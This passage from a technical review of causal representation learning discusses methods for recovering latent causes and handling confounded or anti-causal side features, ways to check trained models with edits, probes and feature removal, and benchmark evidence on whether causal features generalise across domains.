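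Ng and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated data with three latent variables and two graphs. The method found the correct arrows in both graphs, and the learned variables matched the true ones except for the mixing the theorem predicts. They left tests on real data to future work.

### When some of the latent variables are on record

Sometimes one of the causes behind an image is recorded as a number. For example, a robot's camera image depends on the angles of its joints, and a sensor may record one of them. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries*, use such a recorded cause to recover the others. They assume that the causal graph of the latent variables is known, condition on the recorded variable, and check which of the remaining variables become independent. Each group that becomes independent of the others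 can be recovered as a block.

The graph has to be known because conditioning can also make variables dependent. In one of Kim and colleagues' image datasets, a ball, a hole and the water level determine how water flows out of a container. Conditioning on both the recorded ball size and the recorded flow made the water level and the hole dependent, and the learned representation mixed them. Their algorithm tries subsets of the recorded variables and keeps the one that yields the most separate groups, which in this case was the ball size alone.

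The earlier table of independences shows what to record for a side feature. The label is enough if the side feature is anti-causal. If it is confounded and the core feature causes the label, only a record of the confounder would help.

The theorem also requires the recorded variable to have enough different values, and these must change the shape of the other variables' distributions in varied ways. The anti-causal small model fails this condition because the label shifts the means of C and A but not their variances. The mixing function must also preserve volume. This is a strict condition, but it still allows A to be replaced by C + A, since that doesn't change any volume. Only the assumed graph rules out this replacement, and the method can't correct the graph if it is wrong.

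Kim and colleagues leave unobserved confounders to future work. They point to CRID, a 2024 method by Li, Pan and Bareinboim that models such confounders. CRID also uses a known causal graph and needs data from interventions.

### Letting the latent variables depend on each other

Another approach recovers the latent variables without assuming anything about why they depend on each other. Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding*, describe such a result from earlier in 2026. The latent variables may have almost any joint distribution, including one produced by a hidden common cause. Each environment multiplies each variable by its own factor, and if the factors vary enough, the variables can be recovered from a linear mixture up to order and scale.

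This condition would settle the dispute about the two-channel scan. If a hospital prints the marks at half strength, the second channel becomes C + A/2. In the anti-causal account, the second channel is the side feature S, and multiplying S by a single factor cannot produce C + A/2. But this conclusion again depends on the assumption that each feature became stronger or weaker as a whole.

Xu and colleagues use this result, along with three others, for a different purpose. Ni distinguishes two aims in work on hidden confounding. One can reconstruct the hidden variables, or one can recover the causal relations among the *observed* variables despite the hidden ones. Xu and colleagues pursue the second aim, so their method, LinADMG, starts from variables that someone has already measured. It writes the observed variables as

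X = BX + Z

where B holds the direct effects and Z the noise terms, which hidden common causes can make dependent. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate Z from data in which B stays fixed and the noise changes between environments.
2. Recover B, using the assumption that the causal graph has no loops.
3. Test each pair of noise terms for dependence, and mark dependent pairs as confounded.

When C, Y and A are measured in the small model, the anti-causal version gives an arrow from Y to A and independent noise terms. The confounded version gives no such arrow, but the noise terms of Y and A are dependent because both contain e. The method can also find both an arrow and confounding for the same pair, which many earlier methods rule out. The marks of a portable scanner are an example.

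The third step can miss confounding if the effects of hidden causes cancel. Let two hidden causes U₁ and U₂ be normal with equal variance, and let one noise term be U₁ + U₂ and the other U₁ − U₂. The noise terms have zero covariance, so they are independent even though they share both causes. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that no such cancellation occurs. Without this assumption, they still recover every arrow and never report confounding where there is none.

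The scaling condition, which lets the noise change between environments only by a factor multiplying each term, is more restrictive than it looks. In the confounded small model, the noise terms of Y and A are e and e + n. Suppose that labelling habits vary more in a second hospital, so that the variance of e rises from 1 to 4. The correlation between the two noise terms then rises from 0.71 to 0.89. Multiplying each term by a factor can't change their correlation, so this natural kind of change violates the condition. The condition also concerns all products of four scaling factors. There are 15 such products for three variables and 715 for ten, and if the environments have to distinguish them all, there must be at least as many environments as products. The method still did well in the main scaling simulation, which had ten variables and only 11 environments, so the condition may be much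 stronger than necessary.

LinADMG did less well on a benchmark based on a manufacturing line, where Xu and colleagues hid some of the variables. They scored results by F1, which combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that the method reported, and has a maximum of 1. With the benchmark's original nonlinear mechanisms, both versions tested scored at most 0.09 for arrows. In the larger setting, both scored between 0.55 and 0.58 for confounded pairs, but calling every pair confounded would score 0.57, because 54 of the 136 pairs were confounded. When Xu and colleagues made the mechanisms linear, the better version scored 0.51 for arrows and 0.80 for confounded pairs.

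LinADMG recovers which pairs share a hidden cause, but not the hidden cause itself. That usually takes several measurements of the same cause. In an example from Ni, four observed variables each equal a multiple of a hidden variable H plus independent noise. Their covariances then satisfy

Cov(X₁, X₂) · Cov(X₃, X₄) = Cov(X₁, X₃) · Cov(X₂, X₄)

because both sides contain the same four multiples. If this equation fails, a single hidden cause can't account for the correlations. In the small model, A is the only feature that e affects besides the label, so there is nothing to compare it with.

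### CAUSAL-REP: adjusting for a cause inferred from the image

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, ask for less than the latent variables. They look for features that are both sufficient and necessary causes of the label. A dog's face is sufficient if adding one to a picture without a dog turns on the label "dog", and necessary if removing it turns the label off. Grass is neither. Their method, CAUSAL-REP, scores a feature by a lower bound on the probability that it is both:

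P(label is y if we set the feature to z) − P(label is y if we set it to something else)

Estimating these probabilities requires adjusting for whatever made the feature correlate with others. Wang and Jordan assume that a hidden cause U acts on all parts of the input and that the label depends only on the input, since annotators label what they see. Their method, CAUSAL-REP, fits a model such as a VAE to the inputs and infers U from it. It then predicts the label from the candidate features and U, and keeps the features that still help the prediction.

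The assumed graph matches the clinic. When the model there had only a noisy measurement of the vessels, ordinary training gave the camera a weight of 0.2, because the camera is correlated with age. Including age in the regression reduces the camera's weight to zero.

This works only if U can be inferred almost exactly from the input. Wang and Jordan call this condition pinpointability, and in one example they accept a remaining variance below 0.01. In the clinic, U still has a variance of 1/3 given C and A. With features that each equal U plus independent noise of variance 1, it would take 99 to bring the variance down to 0.01. An image has enough pixels for this to be plausible if U affects most of them, but not if U leaves only a faint trace.

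The method doesn't handle the confounded small model, where e affects the label directly. C and A are independent there, so the first step finds no common cause to adjust for. The regression then gives A a weight of 1/2, as ordinary training does.

If the core and side features are perfectly correlated, CAUSAL-REP captures neither. For example, if every dog in the training photographs stands on grass, and grass never appears without a dog, then any U that makes the pixels independent must determine both features completely. Once U is known, neither feature varies, so the data contain no information about what would happen if one of them did. CAUSAL-REP excludes such features by adding log(1 − R²) to a score that training maximises, where R² is the share of a feature's variation that U explains. This term falls without limit as R² approaches 1. The resulting model may predict badly, but someone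 can see that before deployment, whereas a network that relied on the grass would appear to work very well until it was used on photographs of dogs without grass.

In Wang and Jordan's experiments, CAUSAL-REP did well when correlations were strong but imperfect. They simulated five features with correlations of about 0.95 before adding noise, and two of the features determined the label. When they weakened the correlations in the test data, CAUSAL-REP predicted better than linear regression and nearly as well as a regression that used only those two features. On images of coloured threes and eights, its accuracy stayed close to the best possible as the correlation between colour and digit grew. CAUSAL-REP produces a predictor and a bound on a causal effect, but the features it learns need not match the true latent variables.

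### Front-door adjustment

Judea Pearl's front-door adjustment allows a hidden cause to affect both the input and the label directly. It estimates the effect of x on y through a mediator z, a variable that carries the whole effect. There must be no confounding between x and z, and x must block any confounding between z and y. Then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z | x) · Σ P(x′) · P(y | z, x′)

where do(x) means setting the input to x by intervention, the first sum runs over values of z and the second over other inputs x′. The second sum averages away whatever the input reveals about the confounder.

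Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation*, apply this to images, with an image's meaningful content as the mediator. The method needs cases that combine the content of one image with the whole of another, but the data contain none because each image determines its own content. They approximate the missing cases with style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. The classifier averages its predictions over several redrawn versions, both in training and at test time.

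The confounded small model shows why this can work. Ordinary training predicts C + A/2. Because A has mean 0, averaging these predictions over values of A from randomly chosen other images gives C, the stable predictor, without observing or reconstructing e. But replacing A requires a tool that can already separate C from A. If the "content" includes A, A does not average out, and the method reduces to ordinary training, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge.

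On PACS, the best version averaged 86.8% accuracy on picture styles left out of training, compared with 79.5% for ordinary training. A control trained on the same redrawn images without the front-door formula reached 84.8%, and using the formula only in training gave 84.9%. So most of the gain came from the redrawn images, and nearly all the rest came from averaging predictions at test time. Averaging over altered copies of an image often helps for reasons unrelated to confounding, so these results are weak evidence for the causal account.

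Front-door adjustment is meant to estimate a causal effect, the probability of the label if someone set the image to x. That probability is a useful prediction only if the image causes the label. If a disease produces the image, editing the image doesn't change whether the patient is ill, so the correct estimate for every image is the disease's base rate.

### Proxies for a confounder that shifts

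Proxy methods try to predict well in one particular new environment where the hidden cause has a different distribution. Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed one in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2023). Suppose patients belong to hidden subgroups that affect both the input and the label, and a new hospital has a different mix of subgroups. The training data must include proxies, which are noisy indicators of the subgroup, and a "concept", which is a variable that carries the input's influence on the label. The new hospital needs to supply only unlabelled inputs.

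Katherine Tsai and colleagues, in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024), avoid reconstructing the hidden variable. They look for a bridge function of the proxy and the input whose average, given the input, equals the expected label. Suppose that in the confounded small model there is a proxy W = e + r, where r is independent noise. If e is a hospital's habit of labelling liberally, W could be how often its reports flag some unrelated condition. The bridge function is then C + W, because

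average of (C + W) given C and A = C + average of e given C and A = expected Y given C and A

This equation holds whatever the distribution of e. Suppose e has mean 1 instead of 0 in a new hospital. From the hospital's unlabelled data, we can estimate that W averages (A + 1)/2 for a given A, which gives the predictor C + (A + 1)/2. Its mean squared error is 0.50, the lowest possible using C and A. The old predictor, C + A/2, has an error of 0.75. The "stable" predictor, C alone, does worst here, with an error of 2.00, because the relation between C and the label has shifted along with the confounder.

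Data from a single training hospital aren't enough to find the bridge. In the original hospital, C + A/2 also has the right average, even though it doesn't use the proxy. Only data from a second hospital, where e is distributed differently, show that C + A/2 is wrong and C + W is right. Tsai and colleagues therefore use either several training environments or a concept variable.

The resulting predictor is adapted to one hospital and has to be refitted for the next. The procedure also depends on the proxy keeping the same relation to the confounder. If the new hospital's reports flag other conditions twice as readily, so that W = 2e + r, the same procedure produces C + A + 1, whose error is 2.00, no better than using C alone.

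## Checking a trained representation

A network trained with any of these methods may still rely on the side feature, so the trained model also needs to be checked. One can edit the side feature in an input and see whether the prediction changes, measure accuracy on examples where the side feature points to the wrong label, or vary how strongly the side feature and the label are correlated. One can also test whether the side feature can be predicted from the representation. Each check can pass a model that relies on the side feature or flag one that doesn't, and some of these errors depend on whether the side feature is confounded or anti-causal.

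### Changing the side feature in the input

The most direct check is to change A, leave the rest of the input alone and compare the two predictions, as Veitch and colleagues did when they swapped words in reviews. In the small model (Y = C + e), raising A by one unit raises the ordinary prediction by 1/2, both in the anti-causal version (A = Y + n) and in the confounded one (A = e + n). The prediction of a model that uses only C does not change. The test therefore detects reliance on A but cannot show whether A's correlation with Y is anti-causal or confounded.

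Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, applied this test to a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted Morgan Freeman's name into positive training reviews and Adam Sandler's into negative ones, with no exceptions in one environment and exceptions in 15% of cases in the other. They then measured accuracy on test reviews with no added name, with the name that fits the label, and with the name that fits the opposite label.

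| Training | No name | Fitting name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, strong penalty | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

IRM made the model much less sensitive to the name, but which model is better depends on how often the name misleads. If it misleads in a share q of the reviews, ordinary training scores 87.0 − 29.6q and IRM scores 72.6 − 5.5q, so IRM scores higher only when q is above about 0.6. Ordinary training is still better when the names are pure noise (q = 0.5). A weaker penalty kept average accuracy slightly above that of ordinary training, but removed only about a fifth of the drop in accuracy that misleading names caused.

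Editing a feature to see whether the model's prediction changes is a valid test only if the edit changes nothing else. This is easier for the metal token on an X-ray than for a scanner's image texture. A changed prediction is not always a fault, because some features that don't cause the label, such as a cough in pneumonia, are worth using.

### Accuracy where the side feature disagrees with the label

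If editing is impossible, one can look for existing cases in which the side feature and the label disagree, such as ill patients from a hospital where few patients are ill. A drop in accuracy on these cases suggests that the model relies on the side feature.

The small model shows why it isn't. Suppose the task is to predict whether Y is positive, and A disagrees with the label when A and Y have opposite signs. If the variables are normally distributed, we can calculate the accuracies from the correlations.

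| Data | Model | A agrees | A disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Ordinary training | 95% | 35% |
| Anti-causal | Uses only C | 78% | 64% |
| Confounded | Ordinary training | 90% | 71% |
| Confounded | Uses only C | 69% | 88% |

On anti-causal data, a model that ignores A still loses 14 points when A and Y have opposite signs. This happens mostly when Y is close to zero, and those cases are hard for any model. On confounded data, the same model gains 19 points when the signs differ. If Y is positive while A is negative, e is probably negative too, so C must be large to offset it, which makes the case easy.

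The right baseline is therefore the gap of a model known to ignore A, not a gap of zero. On confounded data, an ordinary model could perform no worse on the disagreeing cases and still rely on A. This problem doesn't arise if the label is a true yes-or-no variable that causes A, because A is then independent of C among cases with the same label.

### Varying the link and the label frequency separately

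Grunenwald and colleagues also built test sets in which they reversed the link between the side feature and the label. They created the side feature in three ways for each of three text collections: by inserting a word determined by the label, by inserting a word influenced by a hidden coin flip that also influenced the label, and by selecting texts in which a feature matched the label. The table shows accuracy after the reversal, first for ordinary training and then for IRM.

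| Origin of the link | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes the feature | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, and it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points when the link stayed as it was in training. The rows can't be used to rank the three origins by how much harm they do, because the researchers set the strength of each link separately. They also trained only a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, and they point out that a larger trainable network may satisfy IRM's penalty without generalising any better.

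A more natural test used biographies, where gender predicts profession. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled them so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one training set, 80% in another, and none in the test set. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, which are harder to distinguish from the rest of the text.

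These experiments kept the classes balanced, so they don't show what happens when label frequency varies. That needs a separate test, because error rates can change with label frequency even if the model ignores the side feature. For example, a rule might predict the label from a shape that matches it 75% of the time. If the label causes the shape, the rule misclassifies 25% of each class, however common each label is. If instead the shape causes the label, and 90% of the cases at a new hospital have the shape that indicates illness, then 70% of the patients there are ill, and the rule misclassifies 4% of the ill patients but 75% of the healthy ones. Overall accuracy is 75% in both cases, so the difference appears only in the error rates for each label.

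Resampling a test set by label can't reveal it, because resampling keeps the mix of inputs within each label fixed. Revealing it requires data from a place where the frequency naturally differs. But hospitals, like those in the X-ray data, tend to differ in several ways, so a drop in accuracy from one to another can't be attributed to a single difference.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from a network's internal representation. If a probe predicts the side feature A well on new cases, the representation contains information about A.

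That information may come entirely from the core feature. Suppose that a representation consists only of C. In the anti-causal small model, C and A have a correlation of 0.58, so a linear probe explains a third of the variance of A overall, but none among cases with the same label. In the confounded version, the probe explains none of the variance overall, but a third of what remains among cases with the same label. A probe, like a training penalty, therefore has to match the causal structure, or it can wrongly suggest that a model uses A.

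Even if the representation contains A, the later layers may not use it. The network in the earlier clinic example can encode which camera took the picture but give it no weight, provided it measures the blood vessels exactly. For example, in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe of a language model's final layer recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times chance, on trials where the model had answered wrongly.

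Finding out whether a model uses a property requires intervening on the representation. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes the method that Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They repeatedly removed the directions from which a linear probe could read a property, then measured how the model's behaviour changed, using the removal of the same number of random directions as a control. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's behaviour depended on it.

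*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies the same idea to individual features, which a second network (a sparse autoencoder) extracts from the model's activations. Removing features that mattered for both the probe and the model's output flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only for the probe.

Removal can give misleading results when the side feature is anti-causal. In the small model, C still predicts A after A is removed, so the procedure would remove C too. Accuracy would then collapse even for a model that had used only C. The random control doesn't help, because a random direction isn't correlated with the label as C is.

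#### Probes that learn the surroundings

A probe's own training data can contain side features. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this with ResNet50, a widely used image network, and 148 kinds of object. For each object, they trained a probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that didn't. They then collected images that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing the object, and trained a second probe to separate those from other images without it.

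The second horse probe, for example, had never been given a picture labelled as containing a horse. Yet on average these second probes detected the objects with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for an object pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. Probes for sinks and toilets, which are different objects found in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Visualisations suggested that the normal car probe responded to roads and vegetation. Probes for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

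The 74% probably overstates the role of the surroundings, since an image wrongly flagged as a car may show a lorry, and wheels are a real part of a car. The normal probes also captured something the network uses. Moving the network's activations along the dog direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, versus roughly 50% for most other classes. Probes generally matched their concepts better if they had the same weights at every position in the image, or if their training data marked where the object was.

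A probe for a side feature such as "hospital" may learn to recognise illness instead, because the two go together in its training data. Testing the probe on data in which hospital and illness are unrelated guards against this.

### Removing sex and data source from brain scans

*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) combined several of these checks on medical images. In one task, a network had to tell from a brain scan whether a person was under 51 or over 57. The researchers chose the training scans so that 90% of each age group were of a particular sex and came from a particular source, either the UK Biobank or the German National Cohort.

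Their method divides the representation into one part for age and others for sex and source. A penalty reduces the mutual information between the age part and the rest. Mutual information measures any kind of statistical dependence and is zero only when the variables are independent. The last two columns of the table show how well the age part predicts sex and source on scans where neither is linked to age.

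| Method | Same links as in training | Links reversed | No links | Predicting sex | Predicting source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 96.3% | 27.2% | 70.2% | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| Rebalanced training data | 91.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% | 47.6% | 48.1% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 51.8% | 50.0% |

The penalty largely removed the two side features, but it lowered accuracy by 12 points on data like the training set. In the chest X-ray test, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the side features were sex and age. The penalty raised accuracy from 42.6% to 70.4% on X-rays where the links between those features and the label were reversed. Rebalancing reached 70.3% on the same X-rays.

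Fay and colleagues treat the side features as confounders and ask for independence without conditioning on the label. Conditioning on the label would fit better. The team created the links by selection, and ageing changes the brain, so the label causes the core feature. Either fact alone is enough to require conditioning, according to the earlier table of independences.

An accurate model also cannot meet the unconditional version on their training data. Suppose a model is right about age 84% of the time and its errors are unrelated to sex. Its predictions would still line up with sex in about 77% of the training scans, because age lines up with sex in 90% of them. The penalty also applies to this harmless agreement, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

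Rebalancing breaks the link in the data instead. It did better on scans with no links (87.3% against 82.6%), but resampling more than tripled the training set. Both methods require someone to have recorded the side features.

### Training on edited examples

Edited inputs can be used to check whether a model relies on the side feature A. Adding them to the training data with their labels unchanged, which is called counterfactual data augmentation, should teach the model not to rely on A. This works only if the edits cover every way that a change in A could affect the input.

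*Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows how counterfactual editing can go wrong if the editor guesses the most likely explanation for each input. In the paper's example, a model predicts whether a review is helpful and should ignore whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and write positively about what they like. The rest are sarcastic, and write positively about what they dislike and neutrally about what they like.

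An editor who sees a positive review will assume the reviewer was satisfied and straightforward, and will write a negative version. The editor won't write the neutral version that a sarcastic reviewer would have written if they had liked the product. The model then learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but may treat neutral ones differently.

This example is weaker than it looks. If the training data include neutral reviews, the same editor would correctly trace them to satisfied sarcastic reviewers and rewrite them as positive, which supplies the missing link. But the general result holds, as a small numerical case shows. Let the brightness of a scan be

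X = Z + U

where Z is 0 for one scanner and 1 for the other, and U is noise that takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45%. Both scanners are equally common, and neither Z nor U has anything to do with the diagnosis.

A complete set of edits pairs brightness 0 with 1, 1 with 2, and 2 with 3, so a model that treats both scans in each pair alike must ignore brightness. An editor who guesses the likelier scanner assumes that a brightness of 1 came from scanner 1 and a brightness of 2 from scanner 0. This pairs 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 2, so the trained model can still distinguish dark scans (0 or 1) from bright ones (2 or 3). That distinction carries some information about the scanner, because 45% of scans from scanner 0 are bright, compared with 55% from scanner 1.

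Mouli and colleagues recommend editing each input under every plausible story, or under stories sampled in proportion to their probability. Human editors would need suggestions for the less obvious stories.

Correcting only the training data can also leave a bias. In *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, Chaibub Neto (2020) studied linear problems in which the label causes the features and a recorded confounder affects both. The paper's method estimates the confounder's effect on each feature and subtracts it.

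Suppose that a symptom score is X = Y + U + n, where U is age, age is correlated with the illness Y, and all three terms have variance 1. The corrected feature is X − U, and a model trained on it predicts (X − U)/2, with an error of 0.5. If a hospital feeds the same model the uncorrected X, the error becomes

0.75 − Cov(Y, U)/2

The error is 0.5 if the covariance of illness and age is 0.5, but 1.0 if it is −0.5. The model learned nothing from age in training, but age still affects its predictions through the symptom. Correcting the test inputs for age as well keeps the error at 0.5 everywhere. This requires a record of each new patient's age, and the correction is wrong if an unrecorded confounder remains.

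### Do causal features transfer better on real data?

All these checks measure how much a model relies on a side feature. They don't show whether avoiding side features improves predictions in new places, which was the goal. By 2020, a large comparison on image data had found that no method, including IRM, systematically beat ordinary training.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, asked the question about the features themselves. They took 16 prediction tasks on tables of personal data, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had separate domains for training and testing, such as different groups of patients. Using published research and expert advice, they sorted the features. For diabetes, the groups were:

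- **Causal:** features that almost certainly affect the label and that the label hardly affects, such as education and having smoked in the past.
- **Arguably causal:** the causal features plus those that may affect the label, even if the label affects them too, such as obesity and diet.
- **Anti-causal:** effects of the label, such as high blood pressure and heart disease.

They trained 42,000 models on these groups and on all the features together, and tuned them on data from the training domains only. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the best accuracy in both the training domains and the new ones, within statistical error. The causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between domains with all features. The causal features did better only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model gave everyone the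 more common label.

Five tasks had clearly anti-causal features. Models trained only on these features did no better than always predicting the more common label, and in two tasks they did very badly in the new domain. Yet adding these features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM and four related methods, and in those tasks none of the five methods beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features.

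One explanation is that the lists of causes were wrong or too short. Nastl and Hardt deliberately used strict criteria, which left 5 causal features out of 7,491 for hospital deaths and 4 out of 23 for income. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) add in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that many of the supposedly causal features had the least stable relation to the label, including place of birth and race in the income task. A true and complete set of causes should have a stable relation to the label, so either some features were misclassified or there were unrecorded confounders.

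Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which the causal feature performs best after the effect of the other features changes sign. But they generated the label from an equation that includes those other features, which would normally make them causes too. The simulation therefore shows that unstable features harm performance, whatever their causal role.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. It repeats the comparison on eight of the datasets. The table shows average accuracy in the new domains.

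| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary training, neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The low scores of IRM and VREx are partly due to tuning, since they are averages over five random settings. The comparison between columns is more informative. For decision trees, nearly all of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal features. The remaining features add only 0.3 points, and the neural network does slightly worse with them. The causal features seem to have scored lower mainly because the strict list left out real causes.

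The evidence for hidden confounding is thin. Reddy and colleagues infer it from changes between domains in the features, the labels and their relationship, but such changes can also come from a visible difference in rules, such as who qualifies for food stamps in each state. Their measurements are also inconsistent. The change in the features plus the change in the label given the features should equal the change in the label plus the change in the features given the label, but for hospital readmission the first sum is 2.13 and the second is 0.18.

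Their remedy of adding features that carry information about the confounder still makes sense. In the earlier proxy example, when the hospital began to label more liberally, a model that used only C did worse than one that also used the confounded A.

The other reading is that effects of the label are often stable enough to be worth using. The five tasks with anti-causal features support this reading, as does the earlier example of coughs and pneumonia. However, anti-causal features performed poorly on their own in two tasks, so this stability has limits.

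The choice of benchmark matters for both readings. Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a dataset can test causal representations only if its side correlations reverse, or become much less informative, in the new domain. This fits the result on film reviews with actors' names, where IRM did better only once most of the names were misleading. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal features do better only when the shift is strong. They question how often the theory's assumptions hold in data like theirs, not the theory itself.

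With a few labelled cases from the new hospital, we can decide whether to trust a particular symptom. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. The causes of the disease remain reliable, and one symptom is known to look different, but nobody knows whether another symptom has changed. We can train one model on the causes alone and another on the causes plus the uncertain symptom, then use the new cases to choose between them.

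For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed to choose between the two models is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new population. In the anti-causal small model, including A lowers the error by 0.5 if its link to the label holds and raises it by 1.0 if A becomes noise, so a modest sample would be enough to detect either difference. In the clinic with the noisy reading of the blood vessels, the camera lowers the error by only 0.07 while its link holds, so choosing would take about seven times as many cases as it would with a difference of 0.5.
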